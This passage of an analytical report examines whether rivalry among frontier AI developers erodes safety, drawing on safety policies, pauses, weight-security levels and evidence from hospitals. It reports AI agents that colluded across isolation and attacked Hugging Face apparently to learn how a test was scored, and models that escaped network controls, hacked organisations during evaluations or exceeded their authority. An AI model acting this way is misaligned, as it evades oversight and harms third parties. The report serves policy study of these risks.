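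Only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company, so few can have seen firsthand whether a rival's progress shortens safety tests. The others had to rely on public information and theory. Saeri and colleagues themselves cite Armstrong and colleagues' race model when they argue that competition discourages caution. If many experts based their views on such models, their agreement adds little to the evidence from the models.

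Experts on a Delphi panel can also come to agree because a persuasive argument spreads among them. One expert reported changing their scores after reading the other comments and concluding that severe harms "can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics". This is how the method should work if the argument is right, but a mistaken argument can spread in the same way, and the later answers are no longer independent judgements.

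The second *International AI Safety Report* is more cautious than the Delphi panel. Bengio and colleagues state that the pace of AI development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management, but they attach no probability to this. Their claim is also about pace, and development could stay just as fast with fewer companies.

The survey is least informative about weight theft, which was not one of the 24 risks. The closest category covers security weaknesses in AI systems of every kind, including leaks of personal data, and was not among the five rated most severe. In their discussion, Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer that invests in securing its weights puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while the benefits go to society at large. This argument omits the developer's own interest in guarding its weights. The experts were not asked about these two incentives, so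 their answers cannot show which is stronger.

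## What developers have done about control risks under competition

If close rivals make developers less careful, there should be some trace of it in what they have written and done. Developers have published safety policies that mention rivals, disclosed a series of incidents in 2026 and paused work several times. Their actions are easier to establish than their reasons, because most of their explanations come from their own public statements.

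### Promises that depend on rivals

Since 2023, Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. An earlier version listed dangerous levels of capability and the protections each would require. It also included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. That commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

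Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under the new version, the company promises to delay a "highly capable" model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, provided no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "highly capable" means roughly that AI could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI has helped to double the pace of progress.

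Anthropic separately promises to delay its own model if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. The delay would last until Anthropic's precautions are at least as good as theirs. But neither promise requires a delay if a careless rival is as advanced as Anthropic.

The promise about leads works much like Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the leader is careful only while it is far enough ahead. One close rival is enough to cancel the promise, so cutting the field from four developers to two would not restore it if the remaining two were level. The promise to match careful competitors depends more on the number of developers. If each competitor has an independent 80% chance of being able to prove that its model is safe, the chance that all of them can is 80% with one competitor, 51% with three and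 33% with five.

Anthropic cites competition as the reason for the rewrite. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen". The rewrite is therefore good evidence that the prospect of careless rivals changed what Anthropic was willing to promise, but not that a rival had already made Anthropic less careful.

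The new policy still allows Anthropic to pause when it has no lead. In an April 2026 clarification, Anthropic (2026) said that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. But it is no longer obliged to pause without a lead, so outsiders can only rely on its discretion.

### When a rival's carelessness becomes an excuse

A rival's weak safeguards can also lead a developer to lower its own. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported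 criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the other developer's is weak if that developer is very careless. It also gets weaker with more rivals, because the least careful of many is likely to be worse than the least careful of a few. For example, if each rival's safeguards had a random score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely, the lowest score would average 33 with two rivals and 17 with five.

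The reasoning behind the clause is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's refusal to help may prevent little harm. But a rival's badly controlled agents don't make OpenAI's own agents less dangerous. Suppose the rival's agents have a 10% chance of escaping and OpenAI's have a 2% chance. The chance of at least one escape is then 11.8%. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until its agents had a 9% chance of escaping, it would still be more careful than the rival, but the chance of at least one escape would rise to 18.1%. The condition about overall risk should rule this out, although OpenAI itself decides whether a change meets that condition.

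Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) partly distinguishes between misuse and misalignment in how it treats rivals' models. The company may consider "what capabilities and mitigations are available on other publicly available models" when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if similar models have few protections. The corresponding test for misaligned systems, meaning those that pursue goals their developer did not intend, does not list rivals' models as a consideration. The list gives only examples, so Google could still take them into account.

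Google DeepMind also warns that some protections are much less valuable to society unless every relevant developer adopts them. All three leading developers therefore have policies that depend partly on what rivals do. These clauses are direct evidence that competitive incentives affect what developers promise. Any effect on safety depends on whether the companies act on the clauses, and OpenAI would at least have to say publicly if it did.

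### What went wrong in 2026

The most serious incident on record took place between 11 and 13 July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

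The attack was worse than a contained unauthorised action because OpenAI did not know about it and so could not stop it. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not catch the intrusion when it happened. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company admitted nobody had been monitoring the model.

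The reason for that gap is the closest thing in the record to a link with competition. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explains that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. A company in a close race has a strong reason to avoid using that extra computing power, which is how resources move from safety to speed in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. But a company without rivals would also like to avoid it, and might make the same mistake about which runs were dangerous.

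OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, after announcing tighter security. A model in training got past the network controls and gained limited internet access, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the model used this access to reach a public chatbot. The stated cause was a configuration error. OpenAI may have resumed training too early because it was worried about its rivals, or it may have missed an error that a developer without rivals would also have missed.

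OpenAI gave a small number of its staff access to a model that could work on one task for a long time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that this revealed new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had not caught. The missed failures look more like a limit of the tests than a result of haste, because OpenAI restricted access at first, as a careful company would.

TechSpot describes OpenAI as one of several firms whose agents hacked other organisations. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The stated cause was again misconfiguration. Some of these failures were linked through a testing contractor that several developers shared, and adding or removing a developer would not have removed that common cause.

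None of these explanations mentions competition. In its August statement, OpenAI attributed its new caution to the Hugging Face attack, the hacking ability of its next model and rapid progress in its own research, and did not mention rivals. METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, so it could not show why managers had left them unmonitored.

That silence is only weak evidence against the competition argument. People in a hurry make more configuration errors, so a misconfiguration can itself result from haste. A company also has little reason to announce that it took a shortcut to beat a rival. Stronger evidence would be an internal message postponing a security fix to meet a launch date, or a record showing that incidents became more common just after rivals released models.

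The incidents provide more evidence about the exposure effect. They suggest that mild failures are common at each developer, in which case having fewer developers helps little. This conclusion does not apply to irreversible loss of control, which is presumably much rarer and may have different causes.

### Pauses with rivals close behind

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI repeatedly stopped work voluntarily and Anthropic postponed its next major model, so a close race does not make caution impossible.

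| When | Developer | What it stopped or delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July | OpenAI | Internal access to its long-running model | Failures that its tests had missed |
| July | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face attack |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Time to strengthen security and monitoring |
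| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | Safety and security work after the failure of 20 September |
| Autumn | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Time to meet its safety standards |
| November to January | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | Better alignment and security for its weights |

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

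The August pause followed a rule OpenAI had written in advance, and it came while competitors were close behind. OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level, and the company concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face.

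The framework did not hold OpenAI back for long. The company first said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than four weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was meanwhile rewriting the framework. The new rules could be stricter or looser, so the rewrite alone does not show whether competition was weakening them.

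OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of restraint, because withholding a finished model directly gives up sales. Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release after the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed the decision in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and said there that new safety requirements were slowing its releases.

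Its rivals kept releasing models that autumn, and new ones from first Google and then Anthropic led Artificial Analysis's index. This is consistent with Gan's model, in which the other two labs slow down only a little when one of three does. A rival's slowdown would also be hard to see, because a company could slow its research while still releasing models it had already finished.

Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year over the long run. At that rate, a company that stopped all progress for 11 days would lose about 0.4 points, and one that stopped for six weeks would lose 1.6. In June, OpenAI was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic, and Google was about 6 points further back. A six-week stop could therefore lose a company first place but would not by itself drop it to third. The actual pauses probably had a smaller effect, because they covered only some of each company's work. At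 the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic were level on the index.

The pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which two evenly matched competitors can't be cautious at all. They fit better with a weaker version, in which a developer may stop for a few weeks after a frightening failure but restart sooner than it would without rivals. Nobody outside the companies can tell how long the pauses would have lasted without competition.

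Competition might even have encouraged some of this restraint, since OpenAI reacted to a public and embarrassing failure as the market-discipline argument predicts. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way, because the company said no particular security incident had prompted it.

### Can one company slow down alone?

Company leaders have mostly said that slowing down alone would put a company at a disadvantage, and have asked for common rules. In September 2026, Axios ran an article headlined *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to only the first of these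 without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that his company would do the same.

That exchange is a small example of the conditional cooperation in Fudenberg and Koh's models, since one developer acted and another matched it. It was also the easiest of the three steps, because a company can admit evaluators without slowing down.

*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and announced that Anthropic would delay its next model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. The worry is that AI systems may soon be able to build more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement.

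Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal hours later. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and wanted developers to prove that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new level of capability. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants common standards so that a careful company does not lose ground to its rivals.

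According to ETV Bharat, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need the general slowdown others had called for, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If a company behind the leaders can delay a model alone, the claim that nobody can slow down without an agreement is too strong. But Meta had no lead to lose, so its delay is weak evidence of what a company in first place would do.

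The leading developers' actions suggest that they can slow down alone for weeks but are reluctant to promise in advance to do so for as long as safety requires. This is a narrower claim than some of their statements suggest. Anthropic removed such a promise in February and then chose to delay a model in November, so a company's written commitments can be a poor guide to its conduct.

Their statements also deserve some suspicion. A developer that describes its pause as a sacrifice looks responsible, and common rules could burden a competitor more than the company proposing them. OpenAI has not disclosed figures showing how much its competitive position suffered. Still, Altman and Brockman write that they want many companies to succeed, and that competition brings progress and choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They object to rivals with lower standards, which would be a problem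 even with only two companies.

Common rules would require developers to measure progress the same way, and the measure OpenAI proposes is imperfect. It would rely mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, along with other tests. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculates its published scores with its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing often requires catching cheating quickly, which would be hard with a measure that misses some progress and that each company calculates for itself.

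### Why comparing developers does not settle it

Another way to look for an effect of competition is to compare leading developers with those struggling to catch up. If pressure makes companies careless, the ones behind might have worse safety practices.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, lists 12 developers that have published a safety policy. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none of the Chinese companies near the frontier. This may mean that companies further behind are less careful, but the Chinese companies also work under different laws, and most of them publish their models' weights, which makes some of the usual safeguards impossible to maintain. The list also includes Naver, G42, Cohere and Magic, although none of them is a leading developer.

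A published policy is also a poor measure of what a developer does. OpenAI had one when its unmonitored agents attacked Hugging Face. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to anyone else. Developers' scores on any index that grades public documents will partly reflect how well they write those documents.

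Testing time seems more promising, because a company in a hurry could cut it. But testing less often can sometimes improve the tests. Anthropic used to require itself to repeat its safety evaluations every three months. It found that this schedule led teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. Its most recent evaluations had been three days late, which it said had allowed better testing. An outsider who looked only at the number of tests or the missed deadline would have concluded that Anthropic was becoming careless. OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests that can run more often, so a shorter testing period could reflect either better tools or haste.

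Counts of incidents are no easier to compare, because a company that monitors its agents closely will discover more failures. Suppose a developer has ten incidents in a year and notices 20% of them, so it reports two. If it has five the next year and notices 80%, it reports four, doubling its reported count even though the actual number has halved. A developer that reports no incidents may be very safe or may not be monitoring for them. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August 2026, which may partly explain what it disclosed afterward.

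Changes over time are also hard to attribute to competition, because models became much better at hacking during 2026 while competition grew closer in some respects. An agent from two years earlier might have been unable to exploit the same gap in its sandbox. More incidents would therefore have been likely in 2026 even if a single company had built all the models.

Above all, there is no comparable market with fewer developers to study. The leading companies all compete in the same market, so comparing the leader with the fourth-placed company shows at most how a company's position affects its behavior, not how either would behave if two of the others disappeared. Causation may also run the other way, since a leader can afford more safety staff and has more dangerous models to guard.

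A better study would follow each company over time and check whether it shortened its tests, granted more exceptions to its security rules or resumed paused work early after a rival unexpectedly released a much stronger model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models within ten days of one another in November 2026, which suggests that they watch each other's schedules. Researchers would need the companies' internal records to tell whether any of them skipped a test to keep up. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit might be able to examine those records.

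## How well competing developers protect their weights

A developer that keeps its agents under control can still have its weights stolen, so the incidents and pauses of 2026 are poor evidence about theft. Direct evidence is scarce, since developers describe their security only in outline, partly to avoid helping attackers, and successful thieves usually keep quiet.

### RAND's five security levels

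People who discuss weight security often use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, then defined five security levels by the attackers each is meant to stop.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
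| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations, which can carry out more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities |

Each security level (SL) includes all the protections of the levels below it. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 it judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

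The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Even an inspector with full access to a company might therefore struggle to confirm that it had reached SL4.

SL5 was still some years away in 2026. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with frontier developers and government partners, covers the requirements that take longest to meet, such as new buildings and specialised hardware. Some of these requirements differ greatly from current practice, and developers that want the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 have to start now.

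### What outsiders know about each developer

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to say that their best models might help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. They also said that their security kept extremists from stealing the weights, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. To support that claim, a company would need roughly SL3, the RAND security level for stopping attackers such as well-funded terrorist groups. The essay questions the companies' security claims and notes that some of the companies did not claim to be secure against hacker groups.

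These claims do not cover theft by a determined state. When Anthropic introduced stricter security in May 2025, its policy did not require protection against sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended roughly SL2 for a model that could greatly help with cyberattacks and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. These were targets and do not show what level Google had reached.

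The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that developers do not publish the security level they have reached. The speaker also says that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops and other hardware, although this is becoming less common. If so, those companies fall short even of SL2, because RAND's SL2 benchmark allows weights only on servers.

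The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares developers on their general safety practices, not specifically on how well they protect their weights. Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI at 2.28, Google DeepMind at 2.01 and Meta at 1.32. xAI scored 0.65, and Mistral came last of the nine with 0.33. If security against theft followed the same pattern, the three leaders would be fairly close together and xAI far behind them.

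There are good reasons to doubt that a low grade means weak weight security. Ten of the 37 indicators concern how much information a company shares, so a secretive company could guard its weights very well and still get a low grade. Z.ai and DeepSeek also scored below 1, but they publish the weights of their main models, so they have less to guard. The gap in weight security between the leading developers is unknown.

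In August 2026 the European Commission used its powers to enforce the EU's AI Act for the first time, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent "humans or AI" from stealing the models. She did not name the companies, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests for information.

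Reports differ on how widely the Commission asked about security. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies had received questions about copyright, while Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing more than 30 companies' replies about safety and security. Arab 48 adds that receiving questions does not mean a company has broken the law.

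The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to protect them, and the buildings and machines that house them, against cyberattack. The European Commission can fine a company for inadequate precautions by up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Three percent of $81 billion, Anthropic's annualised revenue in November, is about $2.4 billion. A credible threat of such a fine would reduce the hazard externality, because the developer would pay for weak security even if a theft harmed only other people.

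### How competition could weaken security

The argument that competition makes theft more likely has several steps:

1. Strong security costs money and slows research.
2. A developer that pays for it alone therefore falls behind its rivals.
3. Staff move between rivals and take valuable knowledge with them.
4. With more developers, more companies hold weights that are worth stealing.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued for the first two steps in its 2025 response to a US government request for ideas on AI policy. It said that AI and computing companies invest too little in protecting their technology from states, and called this a "clear market failure". The public would benefit from better protection, but a company that invested enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers would risk falling behind its competitors.

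There is good evidence that strong security slows research. RAND found that SL4 requires developers to sacrifice much more productivity and convenience than the lower levels do. For example, they have to limit how many people can use the weights directly. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce that number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests that developers could avoid some of this loss by giving researchers software that lets them work with a model without being able to copy it.

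OpenAI has also said that security slowed its work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it introduced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", according to Conger in *Autonomous Threat*. Those controls were meant to contain OpenAI's own agents, so measures against thieves could slow research more or less. Some measures probably serve both purposes, since limits on what leaves a company's network can obstruct both an agent and a thief.

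The claim that a company would fall behind if it alone paid for this security has less support. IFP doesn't measure how far behind the company would fall. As a rough illustration, if security slowed a developer's progress by 10% for a year, the developer would end the year about five weeks behind. In a race as close as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, it could lose first place as a result. SL5 might slow a company much more, and for longer.

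Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model, partly to secure its weights better, also shows that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay to improve security, though Anthropic may still spend less on security than the public would want.

A simple example separates the effect of rivalry from the hazard externality. Suppose each of two developers can spend 1 on strong security that reduces its own expected losses from theft by B. If only one buys the security, it also loses 3 in business to the other. A developer without a rival would buy it if B is more than 1, but a developer with a rival would buy it only if B is more than 4, whatever the rival does. If B is 2, neither buys it, although both would gain from a rule requiring them to.

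One close rival is enough to cause this problem, so cutting the field from four developers to two would not solve it. Rivalry could also increase B, because the developer would lose more customers if a thief passed its weights to a competitor. The hazard externality would remain even without a rival.

IFP proposes that the government help developers build large data centres quickly in special zones, with faster permits and easier financing, and require strong security in return. Companies could then move faster by adopting security measures that would otherwise slow them down. The proposal does not try to change the number of companies.

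Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, similarly call for public funding of protections that "individual companies cannot justify commercially". They drew their priorities from interviews and a workshop with experts. Better ways to share information about threats and incidents ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. None of their ten most important priorities is a limit on the number of developers.

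Their agreement with RAND is not independent evidence, because two of the researchers behind the 2024 security levels also helped write this paper. Some of its writers also work for companies that could profit from the recommendations. They disclose this conflict of interest, and independent reviewers took it into account.

### Staff who move between rivals

An employee who joins a competitor is more likely to take knowledge than weights, because a frontier model's weights are enormous files, while an engineer can remember how the company trained the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that some of this knowledge can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND therefore considers it far harder to contain than weights, which a company can keep in a few places.

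In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential information about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. More developers would give staff more chances to change jobs, which might lead to more leaks of this kind.

The effect on theft by outsiders is less clear. A technique that spreads between companies narrows the gap between them, which can intensify a race, but it does not give a criminal group a working model. It could help a state that has its own researchers and chips. Know-how may stay valuable longer than weights, because a company can use a good technique in every later model.

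Having fewer companies would not necessarily reduce staff movement between them. When a company closes or merges, many of its staff may leave at once, some of them unhappy about losing their jobs. RAND lists disgruntled employees among the attackers that a company should be able to stop only if its security meets Security Level 3 (SL3) or higher.

### Known leaks, thefts and intrusions

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Meta had given copies of its model to outside researchers, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked the Mistral model, so neither leak required a break-in at the developer.

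No theft of the weights of a leading closed model is publicly known. The known cases mostly involve other information:

| Case | What outsiders obtained or allegedly obtained | Did they obtain weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | A copy of a language model | Yes |
| Mistral, 2024 | A copy of a model approaching GPT-4's performance | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Details of its technology from an internal discussion forum | No |
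| Google, former engineer convicted in 2026 | Files about the chips and software in its AI data centres | No |
| xAI, 2025 lawsuit | Confidential information about Grok | None reported |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's agents gained access to its systems | None reported |
| Alleged distillation by Chinese companies | Answers from American models | No |

The OpenAI intrusion became public in July 2024, more than a year after it happened, when the *New York Times* reported it. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. In the Google case, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had an ordinary employee's access, so Google's defences against outsiders would not have stopped him.

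The lack of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If three thefts had taken place and each had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 73% chance that all three were still secret. The lack of a known theft is better evidence against frequent theft by criminals, who would often try to sell a model or demand a ransom.

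People can also gain access to a restricted model without taking its weights. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the subcommittee's chairman said at a June 2026 hearing that a developer had judged its most advanced model too dangerous to release publicly and had shared it with roughly 50 large companies. An intruder who used one of those companies' accounts could misuse the model, but as long as it ran on the developer's computers, the developer could close the account and keep the weights.

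Distillation, which also leaves the weights in place, appears to be far more common than theft. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models.

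The findings come from a political body that wants the US government to act against Chinese developers, and they do not rule out that those developers could have made similar progress alone. Still, large-scale distillation is weak evidence that a company has not stolen its rival's weights, because a company that already had them would have less reason to collect millions of answers from the rival's model.

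### What stolen weights are worth

Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by about four months, which limits what a thief gains. Someone who stole one of those closed models on the day of its release would be about four months ahead of anyone using open-weight models. That lead would be about one month if the theft came three months after release and about seven if it came three months before, so a developer's unreleased models are the most valuable target.

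The thief also needs computing power, and how much depends on the purpose. According to RAND's 2024 figures, training GPT-4 cost $78 million, and running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $1 million would buy at least 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words. Newer models may cost more to run, but a terrorist group that needs a few thousand answers would not need a data centre, while a state that wanted to run huge numbers of copies of the model as researchers would.

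A few months' lead matters most in hacking. Conger reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each given a small group of organisations early access to models built for cybersecurity. The aim is for defenders to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Suppose these repairs take five months and an equally capable open-weight model appears after six. The defenders would finish in time, unless a thief took the restricted model on the first day. Attackers would then have five months to use it against unrepaired systems.

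Biological weapons are a different problem because there may be no quick repair. With closed models, a developer can at least notice misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in September 2026, Anthropic said people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it had banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this only because the models ran under its supervision, and it would have no such supervision over a stolen copy.

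Open-weight models may also be weaker than restricted ones in the abilities that matter most to an attacker. CBS News reports that Moonshot says Kimi K3, its most powerful open-weight model, trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, though it beats some closed models on particular tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute and Epoch AI have estimated that open-weight models' lag in hacking ability is closer to six months than four.

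Stolen weights would become more valuable if developers near the frontier stopped publishing theirs. US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. A ban on using them in the United States would make little difference to a thief, who could still download them elsewhere. If the Chinese companies stopped publishing altogether, a theft could give a group abilities it could not otherwise get for years.

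### Would fewer companies be harder to rob?

The strongest argument for consolidation is that it could raise every remaining company to a higher security level. SL4 requires security staff with experience of state attackers, and such staff are scarce. SL5 requires specially designed facilities. A government could more easily afford to help two companies reach SL5 than six.

RAND's scale helps explain why Forethought expects centralisation to be less effective at preventing theft by China than by weaker attackers. Suppose six developers are at SL3. A leading state could use its standard operations against all six, since RAND thinks such a state can carry out more than 100 a year. If only two developers remained and both reached SL4, those operations would probably fail, as would attacks by less capable groups. But the state could still aim one of its few top-priority operations at each company.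 Going from six companies to two would therefore do little to prevent theft by the strongest states unless the remaining two reached SL5.

With six companies at SL4, such a state might not have enough top-priority operations to target them all. That limit offers little protection if the state wants only the best model, or if stealing one model would be enough.

In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies argued against concentration in an open letter about open-weight models. They wrote that closed models "can be breached" and that relying on a small number of them "compounds that risk", Formosa Deportiva reports. They are right that each breach would matter more if a few companies held all the most capable models, but this would not necessarily make breaches more likely. The companies have a commercial interest in the question, because Nvidia sells chips to many developers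 and Meta publishes some of its models.

Consolidation could fail to improve security if the merged company combined several firms' weights and staff without limiting who could access the weights. It could also temporarily raise the risk of theft, because a developer forced out of the market would still have near-frontier weights while its income fell and its security engineers looked for other jobs. A government that limited the number of developers would therefore need a plan to destroy those weights or move them somewhere safer.

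## Evidence from banks, hospitals, vehicle inspection and nuclear power

There is no second frontier AI market with a different level of competition to compare with the first, but other industries allow such comparisons. Economists have studied cases where governments changed the rules of competition and cases where some firms had more local rivals than others. More competition made outcomes better in some cases and worse in others, and the reasons for the difference matter more for AI than the average result.

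### Hospitals before and after fixed prices

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried hospital competition twice. From 1991, local health authorities and some family doctors bought care from hospitals under annual contracts, and hospitals could compete on price as well as quality. A new government dismantled most of that market in 1997. In January 2006 patients gained the right to choose their hospital for planned treatment, and hospitals received a fixed price for each patient they attracted.

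Economists have judged both reforms mainly by deaths after heart attacks. Ambulances usually take heart attack patients to the nearest hospital, so a hospital cannot easily improve its figures by choosing healthier patients.

*Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2000) compared about 200 hospital trusts in the first market between 1995 and 1998. It measured competition by the number of trusts within 30 minutes' drive of each one, adjusted for the local population. On average, 19% of heart attack patients died in hospital within 30 days. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition raised that rate by 0.9 percentage points.

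The main doubt is that hospitals with many neighbours tend to be in cities, where patients may be poorer and sicker. Propper and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and for local unemployment, but a comparison of different places at one time can always miss other differences between them. Burgess, Gossage and Propper (2008) therefore also used changes in competition over time, and again found that quality was worse where competition was stronger.

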